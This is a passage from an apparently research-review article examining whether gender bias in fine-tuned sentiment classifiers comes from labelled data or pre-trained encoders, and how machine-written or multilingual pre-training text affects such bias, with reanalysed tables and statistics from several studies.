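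## Does the bias come from the labelled data or from the pre-trained model?

A fine-tuned sentiment classifier can acquire gender bias from the text used to pre-train its encoder or from the labelled examples, and experiments suggest that both contribute. Classifiers pick up gender differences from their labelled data, but pre-training can weaken or reverse these differences and add new ones. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over to the classifiers fine-tuned from it. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who wants a fairer classifier should look for a better pre-trained model; otherwise, repairing the labelled data is more promising.

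### Three classifiers trained on the same labels

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, trained three classifiers on SST-2, a set of phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative. One used word counts, one was a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions), and one was BERT. The test set contained 800 sentences such as "This boy is a pilot", built from 20 pairs of noun phrases and 20 professions. These sentences form 400 pairs and express no opinion. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi subtract the male score from the female one, so the differences below have the opposite sign from theirs:

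| Classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean polarity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 82.7% | −0.035 |
| BiLSTM | 84.1% | −0.077 |
| BERT | 93.0% | +0.040 |

All three differences were significant. In the labelled data, 59.9% of the 601 sentences with a female noun were positive, compared with 53.5% of the 1,182 with a male noun. The word-count model learned only from these data, so its bias towards female versions must come from them. The BiLSTM also used pre-trained GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers summarising how people use it in a large body of text. Either these vectors or the network itself could explain why the BiLSTM's difference was twice as large.

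BERT learned from the same labels but favoured men. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that a bias from pre-training may be responsible. Their results for individual professions support the idea that pre-training can override quirks of the labelled data. SST-2 includes several positive reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*, and "secretary" was among the three highest-scoring professions for both the word-count model and the BiLSTM, but not for BERT. However, BERT differs from the other two classifiers in architecture as well as in pre-training. The study also reports only one result per classifier, and another random seed might have given a different one.

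BERT's average difference was +0.040, but the difference varied widely between professions. The male versions scored 0.132 higher for flight attendants, 0.126 higher for bartenders and 0.116 higher for clerks. Pilots had the largest difference in favour of women. About 72% of flight attendants and 86% of clerks in the United States were women, while most pilots were men, so BERT did not simply give lower scores to people in jobs unusual for their gender. Each profession's difference comes from only 20 pairs, and the largest differences among 20 professions will be partly due to chance.

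As a control, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi replaced the profession with "person", as in "This woman is a person". The mean polarity difference was −0.039, in favour of women. Naming a profession moved the average by 0.079 towards men, so a tester who used only the control sentences would have reached the opposite conclusion about BERT.

The choice of nouns mattered just as much. BERT scored sentences about a bachelor 0.404 higher than the same sentences about a spinster. Every noun pair appears with the same 20 professions, so the overall mean is the average of the 20 noun-pair differences. "Bachelor" and "spinster" contribute 0.404/20, or about 0.020, which is half of BERT's overall mean. Without them, the mean would be about +0.021. The two words differ in more than gender, since "spinster" suggests a lonely old woman and "bachelor" a carefree young man. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi see this as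 a stereotype that the model has absorbed from society. They may well be right, but the difference is little evidence of how BERT scores "he" and "she".

### Removing or balancing the gendered words

To find out what the labelled data contribute, Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned seven base models on three kinds of training data: the original film reviews, the reviews without gendered words, and a balanced set with a male and a female version of every review. Creating such a balanced set is called counterfactual data augmentation. They did this for each of their three term sets, of 5, 17 and 341 word pairs, and measured bias with the same words they had removed or balanced.

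This gives nine results for each of the seven base models, or 63 in all. They come from 49 trained classifiers, because the seven trained on the original reviews were used for all three term sets. The difference between male and female versions was highly significant in 57 results, with male versions scoring higher in 41 and female versions in 16. Of the other six results, one was significant at a weaker level and five were not significant.

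Jentzsch and Turan conclude that changing the labelled data had no considerable effect, and that the bias is more likely to come from the base models. Sorting their results by the kind of training data gives a different picture:

| Training data | Male versions higher | Female versions higher | Not highly significant | Average size of the mean polarity difference | Average mean absolute difference |
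|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0059 |
| Gendered words removed | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.0022 | 0.0050 |
| Balanced | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.0011 | 0.0049 |

With balanced data, the strong tendency to favour men disappears. The effect differs between base models, as their mean polarity differences show. Each cell lists the results for 5, 17 and 341 word pairs:

| Base model | Original | Words removed | Balanced |
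|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | +0.0009, +0.0004, +0.0016 | +0.0010, −0.0015, +0.0008 | −0.0012, −0.0008, −0.0003 |
| BERT base | +0.0013, +0.0015, +0.0035 | +0.0031, +0.0020, +0.0041 | 0.0000, −0.0002, +0.0005 |
| BERT large | −0.0016, −0.0032, +0.0009 | +0.0046, −0.0011, +0.0042 | +0.0011, +0.0034, +0.0015 |
| RoBERTa base | +0.0016, +0.0016, +0.0020 | +0.0009, +0.0007, +0.0010 | −0.0002, +0.0002, 0.0000 |
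| RoBERTa large | +0.0015, +0.0025, +0.0023 | +0.0015, +0.0023, +0.0021 | +0.0004, +0.0004, +0.0018 |
| ALBERT base | +0.0011, +0.0002, −0.0023 | −0.0004, −0.0044, +0.0009 | +0.0021, −0.0034, −0.0014 |
| ALBERT large | +0.0086, +0.0130, +0.0137 | +0.0034, −0.0032, −0.0032 | −0.0008, −0.0009, +0.0034 |

Balancing brought the mean polarity difference to within 0.0002 of zero for RoBERTa base and within 0.0005 for BERT base, for every term set. For RoBERTa large, it removed most of the difference with the sets of 5 and 17 pairs but only about a fifth with the set of 341. DistilBERT changed from favouring men to favouring women, and BERT large and ALBERT base showed no consistent improvement.

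Jentzsch and Turan's conclusion fits the mean absolute difference better. For the six base models other than ALBERT large, this difference averaged 0.0046 with the original data and 0.0045 with balanced data. Swapping the gendered words changed a typical review's score about as much with balanced data as with the original data, but the changes cancelled out more often.

Balancing the training data is a better test of how to reduce a bias than of where it came from. A classifier trained on both versions of every review, with the same label, learns directly that gender doesn't matter. This could offset a bias from either pre-training or the labels. The balanced set was also twice as large, which might have affected the results. After training with balanced pronouns, BERT large gave identical scores to both versions of 14,811 reviews, compared with 8,693 after training on the original data.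 Many scores may have been so close to 0 or 1 that the swap no longer made a measurable difference.

Removing the gendered words from the training data gives better evidence of where the bias comes from. A word-count model trained without "actor" or "actress" has no weight for either, so its polarity difference for that pair is exactly zero. All 21 encoders trained without the gendered words still had a highly significant difference. RoBERTa base lost about half of its difference, RoBERTa large hardly changed, and BERT base favoured men more than before. These encoders must have relied on what they learned about the words in pre-training.

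The labelled data can still influence such a bias indirectly. Suppose that "actress" never occurs in the labelled data, but pre-training has given it a representation that partly resembles that of "romance". If the reviewers in the labelled data liked romances, fine-tuning raises the score for "romance" and, to a lesser extent, for "actress". If they disliked romances, it lowers both. The association between the two words comes from pre-training, but the labels determine whether it raises or lowers the score for "actress".

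All of these differences are small, and Jentzsch and Turan report one classifier per combination, without estimating how much the results vary between random seeds. A change from +0.0016 to −0.0002 in a single base model could be partly due to chance. The shift across all 21 balanced results is harder to attribute to chance, although those results are not independent. Jentzsch and Turan also retrained classifiers for 21 conditions with different batch sizes (the number of examples processed at once) and found no sign that batch size affected bias.

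### Do larger models have more bias?

Jentzsch and Turan also conclude that bias increases with model size within each family of base models. These are the mean absolute differences of the classifiers they trained on the original reviews:

| Base model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | 5 pairs | 17 pairs | 341 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 | 0.0021 | 0.0035 | 0.0047 |
| BERT base | 12 | 110 | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.0056 |
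| BERT large | 24 | 340 | 0.0031 | 0.0069 | 0.0082 |
| RoBERTa base | 12 | 125 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 |
| RoBERTa large | 24 | 355 | 0.0024 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 |
| ALBERT base | 12 | 11 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0089 |
| ALBERT large | 24 | 17 | 0.0086 | 0.0155 | 0.0172 |

The pattern holds except that the two RoBERTa models have the same value for pronouns. Over all three kinds of training data, the large model had a higher value than its base version in 22 of 27 comparisons and a lower one in four. This applies only to the number of layers within a family, since ALBERT has by far the fewest parameters and the largest differences.

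The mean polarity difference doesn't follow the pattern. BERT base favours men with both pronouns and the 17 pairs, while BERT large favours women. The two RoBERTa models are almost equal for pronouns, at +0.0016 and +0.0015. A larger model's scores may change more when the wording changes, without favouring one gender more strongly.

Jentzsch and Turan describe DistilBERT's biases as about half the size of those of BERT and RoBERTa, but their results only partly support this. On the original data, DistilBERT's values are roughly half those of BERT large with the two longer term sets, but they are close to those of BERT base and higher than those of RoBERTa base in two of the three sets.

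They also found larger differences with longer term sets and took this as a sign that most of the added words carry bias. A simpler explanation is that a longer set changes more words in each review, which would usually move the score further even if every word had the same small effect or some replacements were just awkward.

### Why comparing base models does not isolate the pre-training text

If classifiers built on different base models have different biases, the text that the models learned from might be the cause. Jentzsch and Turan state that all seven models used similar text, a collection of books and English Wikipedia. That is incomplete for RoBERTa, whose developers added news articles, web pages and a collection of story-like web texts, and used about ten times as much text in total as BERT's developers.

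BERT and RoBERTa also differ in their tokenisers, the programs that split text into words and word fragments. RoBERTa's tokeniser has a vocabulary of 50,265 items and distinguishes capital letters, while those of the BERT models in the study have 30,522 items and ignore capitals. The two tokenisers may split a rare word such as "masculism" differently, so the same swap can produce different inputs. Jentzsch and Turan also converted all reviews to lower case, which makes them less like the text used to pre-train RoBERTa. Any of these factors, or the pre-training procedure, could cause a difference in bias between the two families.

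The largest gaps in the table are between models pre-trained on the same text. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT were all pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, yet their mean absolute differences for 341 pairs range from 0.0047 to 0.0172. RoBERTa base and BERT base have much closer values, although they were pre-trained on very different amounts of text.

ALBERT's large bias may also be partly due to its lower accuracy. The ALBERT classifiers labelled between 69% and 78% of the reviews correctly, and the others between 78% and 84%. Across all 63 results, lower accuracy tended to go with a larger mean absolute difference (a correlation of −0.48).

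The study therefore shows that the choice of base model matters, but it does not show why. To isolate the effect of the pre-training text, researchers have to change only that text and keep the architecture, size and tokeniser fixed, as some later experiments have done.

### Does pre-training raise or lower bias overall?

Every classifier in Jentzsch and Turan's study was built on a pre-trained model, so their results cannot show whether pre-training reduces or increases bias. *Bias Beyond English* compared pre-trained models with a word-count baseline in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, the baseline and a version of BERT were trained on the same Amazon reviews, labelled from one to five stars. The study also included a smaller, distilled version of BERT for every language except Spanish.

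The word-count models were the most biased in all five languages, though often against men. They were also less accurate. *Bias Beyond English* reports F1 scores of 0.53 for the word-count model and 0.65 for BERT on the English reviews, and 0.38 and 0.62 on the Japanese ones. Pre-training may have reduced the bias partly by making the classifiers better at the task.

The pattern of errors also differed. The baselines tended to change particular labels repeatedly, sometimes by a large amount, while the pre-trained models made many smaller changes, some of which went in opposite directions and cancelled out. The baselines' pattern was clearest for race and immigration, where the German baseline often moved a sentence from "very positive" to "very negative" when the person belonged to a minority.

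This is probably because a word-count model is simple. The test sentences are short, and some of their emotion words may be rare in product reviews, so the gendered word has a lot of influence. Swapping a given pair of gendered words shifts the model's sums by the same amounts in every sentence, so sentences with similar scores change label together. In an encoder, the effect of the swap varies with the context.

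The researchers saved the models at 15 points during training and found no clear trend in bias as fine-tuning continued. This makes it less likely that the results depend on when they stopped training.

These findings are compatible with large differences between pre-trained models. Suppose a word-count model has a mean polarity difference of −0.08, and three encoders fine-tuned on the same labels have −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03. Pre-training has reduced the average size of the bias from 0.08 to less than 0.02, but the choice of encoder determines which gender the classifier favours. *Bias Beyond English* compares the baseline with the encoders, while Jentzsch and Turan compare the encoders with each other.

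Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi's BERT is harder to reconcile with the other results, because its difference was about as large as the word-count model's. Pre-training may shift scores towards men by a fixed amount. A shift of 0.075 would turn −0.035 into +0.040, but it would reduce −0.077 almost to zero. If the labels favoured neither gender, the same shift would create a bias. Whether pre-training reduces bias would then depend on the bias in the labelled data.

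### The same labels with two base models

That explanation treats the two sources as separate amounts that add up. To test it, researchers need to combine many datasets with more than one base model. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) did this for Bengali in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* They fine-tuned two base models on each of 19 labelled datasets. The models were mBERT, a version of BERT for 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, pre-trained specifically for Bengali.

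The test data included 25,396 pairs of sentences that explicitly mention men or women, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, classic literature and legal documents. A further set of sentences expressed gender only indirectly, for example through names and kinship terms. Of the 38 classifiers, 23 gave significantly higher scores to male identities and nine to female ones. Counting the datasets by their results with each base model gives this table:

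| | BanglaBERT: male higher | BanglaBERT: female higher | BanglaBERT: no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **mBERT: male higher** | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| **mBERT: female higher** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **mBERT: no clear difference** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two base models showed bias in the same direction with nine datasets and in opposite directions with four. Both favoured men most of the time, so even if the dataset had no influence on the direction, they would be expected to agree on about eight datasets and disagree on about five. The direction of bias a dataset produced with one base model was therefore almost no help in predicting the direction with the other.

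The base model alone doesn't determine the direction of the bias either, since each one produced some classifiers biased in one direction and some in the other. Das and colleagues conclude that bias often emerges from the combination of the two. This fits the example of "actress" and "romance", in which the model learns the association in pre-training and its direction from the labels. However, chance could produce a similar table. The study used a fixed random seed where possible, so it doesn't show how often the direction would change if the same combination were retrained with different seeds.

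With this many test sentences, even tiny differences can be significant. When Das and colleagues compared only the predicted labels, they found a clear relationship with gender in nine of the 38 classifiers. They also tested whether datasets by male developers led to more bias towards men. Developers of 12 datasets answered a survey about their backgrounds. There was no significant relationship (p = 0.77), but 12 datasets are too few to rule one out.

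### Does a base model's bias survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have tested this more directly in other tasks by changing a pre-trained model's bias and checking whether the classifier's bias changes too. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they reduced its tendency to associate occupations with "he" or "she", either by adding random noise to its word representations or by subtracting the part that encodes gender. In another version, they skipped pre-training.

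The classifiers had much the same bias whatever the strength of the correction. They were always 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". The labelled data explained much more of the bias than the pre-trained model did. When the share of biographies with "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was about 6.5% higher. Reducing the pre-trained model's gender association by a typical amount changed the ratio by only about 0.5%.

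This seems to contradict Jentzsch and Turan, but the tasks differ. Biographies of nurses mostly use "she", so gender helps to predict the label, and even a classifier without pre-training learns to use it. In film reviews, gender has much less to do with the label. In SST-2, the share of positive sentences differs by only about six percentage points between genders. A classifier can learn little about gender from such labels, so associations from pre-training may have more influence on the result.

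Steed and colleagues also found that bias was hard to remove by changing the labelled data. Balancing the biographies within each occupation barely changed the classifier's bias. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, they deleted every mention of certain identity terms from the training data. This removed the original pattern of bias only if the model had no pre-training. The pre-trained classifier still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that it relied on how people use the word in the pre-training text. Jentzsch and Turan's encoders also stayed biased after fine-tuning on reviews without gendered words.

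*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more hopeful result for repairing the base model. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an additional objective that penalised bias. They then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective. Bias in the new task fell, so some of the benefit carried over. The method may work better than correcting word representations because it changes how the whole network uses them. Steed and colleagues regard the result as consistent with theirs, since in both cases fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

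In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) distinguished the amount of bias in summaries from its pattern. They replaced the names in short biographies with names from other countries but left the stated nationality unchanged. When they gave a French athlete the name Naoki Tsukahara, the summary gave his birthplace as Tokyo. With BART as the base model, this kind of error occurred in 27% of summaries for Asian names and 3% for American names.

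The countries with the most errors were those whose names BART already associated most strongly with a nationality before fine-tuning (the correlation was about 0.8). Fine-tuning on cleaner data reduced the errors. Adjusting fewer parameters, by training only small added modules, also helped, cutting the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. The same countries remained the worst affected, however. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the errors, but that changing which countries are worst affected may require work on pre-training.

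When newer language models are prompted to do a task instead of being fine-tuned for it, their biases seem to carry over almost unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured gender bias in models' own predictions and again after prompting them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.97 when the models were prompted to reason step by step. General training to follow instructions made little difference. Bias transfer through prompting is less surprising than transfer through fine-tuning, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters.

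Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, offer a possible way to tell whether a bias comes from the labelled data or the pre-trained model. They studied a different kind of bias, the tendency to repeat one answer when many would do. The fine-tuned model Olmo-3-7B-SFT answered "Monarch" all 30 times when asked to choose a random popular butterfly. It gave the same answer in 93% of 30 everyday situations that required this choice, such as decorating a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of cases, but in only 13% when the situation varied.

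Vo and colleagues call a preference "deep" if it survives such rewording and "shallow" if it doesn't. They tested 4,442 questions at four stages of the model's training:

| Stage | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep preferences were in place after pre-training, and later training mainly added shallow ones. Among the fine-tuned model's deepest preferences, 62% matched the pre-trained model's top answer, compared with 21% among the shallowest. Deep preferences were also harder to remove. Further fine-tuning meant to make answers more varied reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3.

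Gender bias in sentiment scores may not behave in the same way, but a researcher could test this by fine-tuning one base model on several labelled datasets and measuring each classifier's mean polarity difference with many rewordings of the same templates. If the pattern holds, differences that persist across rewordings should be similar from dataset to dataset, while those that appear only with particular wordings should vary between datasets.

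## What happens when the pre-training text is written by a machine?

When developers pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa, people had written almost all the text on the web. A developer who collects web text today also collects the output of earlier language models, with whatever gender bias it contains. Anand compared a model pre-trained on journalists' articles with one pre-trained on ChatGPT's versions of the same stories. Classifiers built on the two models favoured men by almost the same amount, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference half as large as the bias itself. Some later studies found that training on model output widens other gender gaps, but none of them measured sentiment scores by gender.

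### How much of the web is machine-written?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since the start of 2025. The public web is the largest source of training text for language models, so later models also learn from this text.

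Pew Research Center's *Internet, Science & Tech* reports a lower share, with one in ten of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026 showing signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. Pew and Visokay and colleagues both took their pages from the web archive Common Crawl and used the same open detector. But Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, corrected for both detectors' errors, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share is higher among recent pages, at 35% for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* None of these figures is the share of machine-written text in a training set, because developers filter and select pages before they use them.

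A study of new websites links the spread of AI text to more positive sentiment and less variety of meaning, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). The study tested six common beliefs about AI text, and The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that only these two held up.

More cheerful training text does not necessarily change the mean polarity difference. If it raises the scores of the male and female versions of a sentence equally, the increase cancels out. The text would affect the difference if language models wrote more warmly about one gender than the other.

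### Two sets of articles about the same events

Anand started with about 25,000 articles by journalists at CNN and the Daily Mail. Each came with a summary written by a person. In April 2023, Anand gave these summaries to ChatGPT one at a time and asked for a news article of the same length as the original. All 25,000 cost about 31 dollars. The two collections differ in several ways:

| | Journalists | ChatGPT |
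|---|---|---|
| Total words | 8,966,581 | 8,798,474 |
| Different words | 159,105 | 90,145 |
| Named entities per article | 40.9 | 22.4 |
| Sentences per article | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 55.5 | 46.5 |

ChatGPT's articles contained about half as many named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like) as the journalists' articles, and their vocabulary was much smaller. VADER, the tool based on word lists, rated ChatGPT's articles as more positive, less neutral and about equally negative. Anand suggests that the positive tone comes from the human feedback in ChatGPT's training.

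The comparison omits how often each collection mentions men and women, which probably matters more for gender bias than vocabulary size. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which news articles by older language models, including GPT-2, contained a smaller share of female words than the articles they were based on. ChatGPT's articles may or may not have the same imbalance.

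Anand then pre-trained one RoBERTa model on each collection, with identical settings and 75 passes through the text. To fine-tune each model, Anand split the 50,000 labelled IMDB reviews at random into two halves, trained a classifier on each half and tested it on the other. Repeating this with four more random splits, for five rounds of two-fold cross-validation in total, produced ten classifiers for each pre-trained model.

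The classifiers based on ChatGPT's articles were slightly more accurate, at 85.8% against 85.1%, and scored higher in all ten comparisons. Both groups were less accurate than the original RoBERTa, which reached 90.8% after pre-training on far more text.

To measure gender bias, Anand swapped gendered words in the test reviews, following Jentzsch and Turan. These are the mean polarity differences:

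| Round | Test half | Journalists' articles | ChatGPT's articles | Journalists minus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | +0.0060 | +0.0042 | +0.0018 |
| 1 | second | +0.0052 | +0.0059 | −0.0007 |
| 2 | first | +0.0065 | +0.0047 | +0.0018 |
| 2 | second | +0.0048 | +0.0024 | +0.0024 |
| 3 | first | +0.0044 | +0.0048 | −0.0004 |
| 3 | second | +0.0056 | +0.0059 | −0.0003 |
| 4 | first | +0.0074 | +0.0067 | +0.0007 |
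| 4 | second | +0.0041 | +0.0025 | +0.0016 |
| 5 | first | +0.0085 | +0.0109 | −0.0024 |
| 5 | second | +0.0040 | +0.0045 | −0.0005 |

All twenty classifiers rated male versions more positively than female ones. The mean polarity difference averaged 0.0056 for classifiers pre-trained on journalists' articles and 0.0053 for those pre-trained on ChatGPT's, and each group had the lower value in five of the ten comparisons. Anand found no significant difference between the two groups (t = 1.712, p = 0.147).

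Both averages are about three times as large as the values Jentzsch and Turan measured for the original RoBERTa base model. Pre-training on so little text may have increased the bias. However, Anand also fine-tuned differently, and measured the original model's accuracy but not its bias, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

### How large a difference could the test detect?

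Anand used a t-test designed for this kind of cross-validation. It divides a single difference by a standard error based on all ten:

t = d₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5)

Here d₁ is the difference between the two pre-trained models on the first test half of round 1. Each s² is the variance of the two differences within a round, or half the squared gap between them. In round 1 the differences are +0.0018 and −0.0007, so the gap is 0.0025 and s₁² is 0.000003125. The five variances average about 0.0000011, and the square root of that average, the standard error, is about 0.00105. Dividing 0.0018 by 0.00105 gives 1.71, which matches Anand's result.

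The numerator is therefore 0.0018, although the ten differences average only 0.0004. The numerator depends on which half came first. Using each of the other nine differences instead would give t values from −2.28 to +2.28 and p-values from about 0.07 to 0.79. None of these results would be significant, so the conclusion doesn't change, but the exact p-value of 0.147 means little.

With five degrees of freedom, t has to exceed 2.57 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The observed difference would therefore have to be at least 2.57 × 0.00105, or about 0.0027, which is roughly half of the bias. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about 0.0037, or two thirds of the bias. If ChatGPT's articles had raised or lowered the bias by a third, the test would probably have missed it.

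The same test did detect a 0.7 percentage point difference in accuracy (t = −11.1). The accuracy difference was nearly the same in every comparison, whereas the difference in bias changed sign from one half of the reviews to the other.

The mean absolute difference looks slightly more favourable to ChatGPT's articles, averaging 0.0114 against 0.0117 and coming out lower in eight of the ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. They aren't independent, because every round reuses the same 50,000 reviews. The formula above gives a t of about 1.24, which isn't significant, and Anand also reports no significant difference.

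### One pre-training run for each collection

Cross-validation repeats the fine-tuning but not the pre-training. Anand pre-trained only one model on each collection and used the same random seed, 42, for both. The experiment therefore compares two particular models, and its t-test does not account for how much they might have changed with another seed. This variation can be large, as Sellam and colleagues found for coreference with their 25 BERT models.

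Suppose the mean polarity difference varied with a standard deviation of 0.002 across repeated pre-training runs on the same articles. The difference between two such runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.0028. An observed difference of 0.0004 would be unremarkable, as would one of 0.0027, the smallest that could be significant in Anand's test. Relying on a single run makes a null result less informative and would have made a positive result less convincing. It also weakens the finding on accuracy, which could reflect a lucky pre-training run.

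Under the same assumption, a researcher would need about ten pre-training runs per collection for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.0027. That is feasible with models this small. Anand estimates that the two pre-training runs together emitted about 3.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as driving a car for 13 kilometres.

The design also limits what could differ between the two models. ChatGPT worked from summaries of the journalists' articles, so the journalists had already chosen the people and events. If the originals mentioned women mostly as victims of crime and men mostly as athletes, ChatGPT's versions would largely do the same, and a sentiment classifier could learn the same associations from either collection. The experiment therefore tests ChatGPT's wording reasonably well, but not its choice of subjects. When people ask a language model for a story about an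 unnamed surgeon or nurse, the model often has to choose the person's gender, and its stereotypes have more influence.

Anand lists further limits. Each collection had roughly ten million tokens (words and word fragments), which is very little by current standards, and news is only one of many kinds of text in a normal training set. ChatGPT also has safeguards against harmful content, which a model without safety training would lack. Each collection was entirely human-written or entirely machine-written, while web text is a mixture. The experiment also covered only one generation, which may be too few to reveal any bias that grows slightly each time a model learns from its predecessor.

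### Does bias grow from one model to the next?

In *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), Taori and Hashimoto found that when a model's outputs are reused as training data, the growth of bias depends closely on whether those outputs resemble random samples from the original data. Suppose 60% of reviews about women and 40% of reviews about men in a dataset are positive, and a classifier can use only gender to predict the label. If it labels new reviews positive at these rates, the next classifier's training data has the same gap of 20 percentage points. If it always chooses the more likely label, it labels every review about a woman positive and every review about a man negative, and the gap grows to 100 points.

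Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed such chains for up to 40 generations, using images instead of text. In one experiment, they used photographs of faces to train a series of image generators on each other's output and a series of classifiers on each other's labels. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority gender group disappeared from the generated images. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably.

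Wyllie and colleagues also found that the damage is easy to overlook. When they checked each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair. Developers of sentiment classifiers could make this mistake if a language model labels both their training and their test reviews. The mean polarity difference avoids the problem because it doesn't use labels.

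Two later studies used text, but measured how models treat men and women in particular occupations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 biographies, up to half of which the model had written itself. Adding its own biographies made the model better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men. In most conditions, Li and colleagues prompted the model to write biographies with a particular kind of bias, so these results partly reflect deliberately biased text. However, a neutral prompt led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations.

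In one test that comes close to measuring sentiment, they measured the share of negative adjectives in the models' stories about people from different cultures. The share rose for Arabic culture when a fifth or half of the training data was machine-written, and fell for Spanish culture at every proportion. This test did not compare men and women.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) address Anand's question more closely in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* because they continued a model's pre-training. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training text for the next round. In one version it completed the openings of real biographies, so about half of each text was its own. In the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. Each round either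 restarted from an earlier model or continued with the latest one.

Their main measure, the equal opportunity gap, summarises how unequally a model recognises men's and women's professions. Zero would mean no inequality:

| Round | Restarted, real openings | Restarted, whole texts | Continued, real openings | Continued, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
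| 1 | 17.51 | 16.39 | 15.84 | 16.36 |
| 2 | 17.40 | 16.44 | 15.37 | 18.82 |
| 3 | 14.15 | 18.15 | 15.90 | 15.64 |
| 4 | 18.34 | 19.66 | 20.37 | 13.93 |
| 5 | 17.92 | 18.90 | 19.38 | 13.45 |

All twenty values after round 0 were higher than the starting value, and the changes mostly followed existing patterns. For example, the gap for nurses moved further towards women, and the gap for professors moved further towards men. In the first round of continued training with real openings, the gap grew while the model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can increase before any loss of ability shows.

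The gap grew less steadily than this conclusion suggests. With restarts and real openings, it fell from 17.40 to 14.15 and then rose to 18.34, so a single value may be off by several points. In the last column, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. Human-written biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.32 to 13.18. The share of CrowS-Pairs sentences in which the model preferred the stereotypical version, another measure of bias, did not rise consistently.

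Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less amplification. They gave language models an artificial trait, such as a mystical, effusive tone or a gloomy view of the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. In the experiments with free-form documents, which most resemble web text, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and the text usually became less coherent when it did. In the other runs, the trait stayed about the same or faded. Growth was common only with a different method, which trained the latest model further each time to prefer its predecessor's answers. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented it.

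The two studies may disagree because Roe and colleagues added traits with a small amount of training, whereas the link between nursing and women was already in Proskurina and colleagues' model. Roe and colleagues also counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. A much smaller shift in polarity scores could still matter to someone comparing classifiers. Anand's average of 0.0056 is about half a point on such a scale, so it could double four times without reaching that threshold.

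*Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes language models, describes another possibility, that machine-written text makes bias harder to detect instead of stronger. A language model might avoid openly insulting women but still describe them in unhappy situations more often than men. Filters for offensive text would let this text through, and a classifier pre-trained on it could learn to score "she" lower. To test this, a researcher could have a model write text on subjects it chooses, pre-train several encoders on that text and several on human text, fine-tune them all the same way, and compare their mean polarity differences.

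## What happens when the pre-training text is multilingual or balanced by gender?

Pre-training on many languages raises the gender bias of sentiment classifiers in some languages and lowers it in others. Balancing the pre-training text by gender weakens stereotypes in several other tasks, but nobody has shown that it also reduces the mean polarity difference. The one experiment that tested sentiment counted label flips instead, and its results depend on a handful of sentences.

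### Separating pre-training from labels

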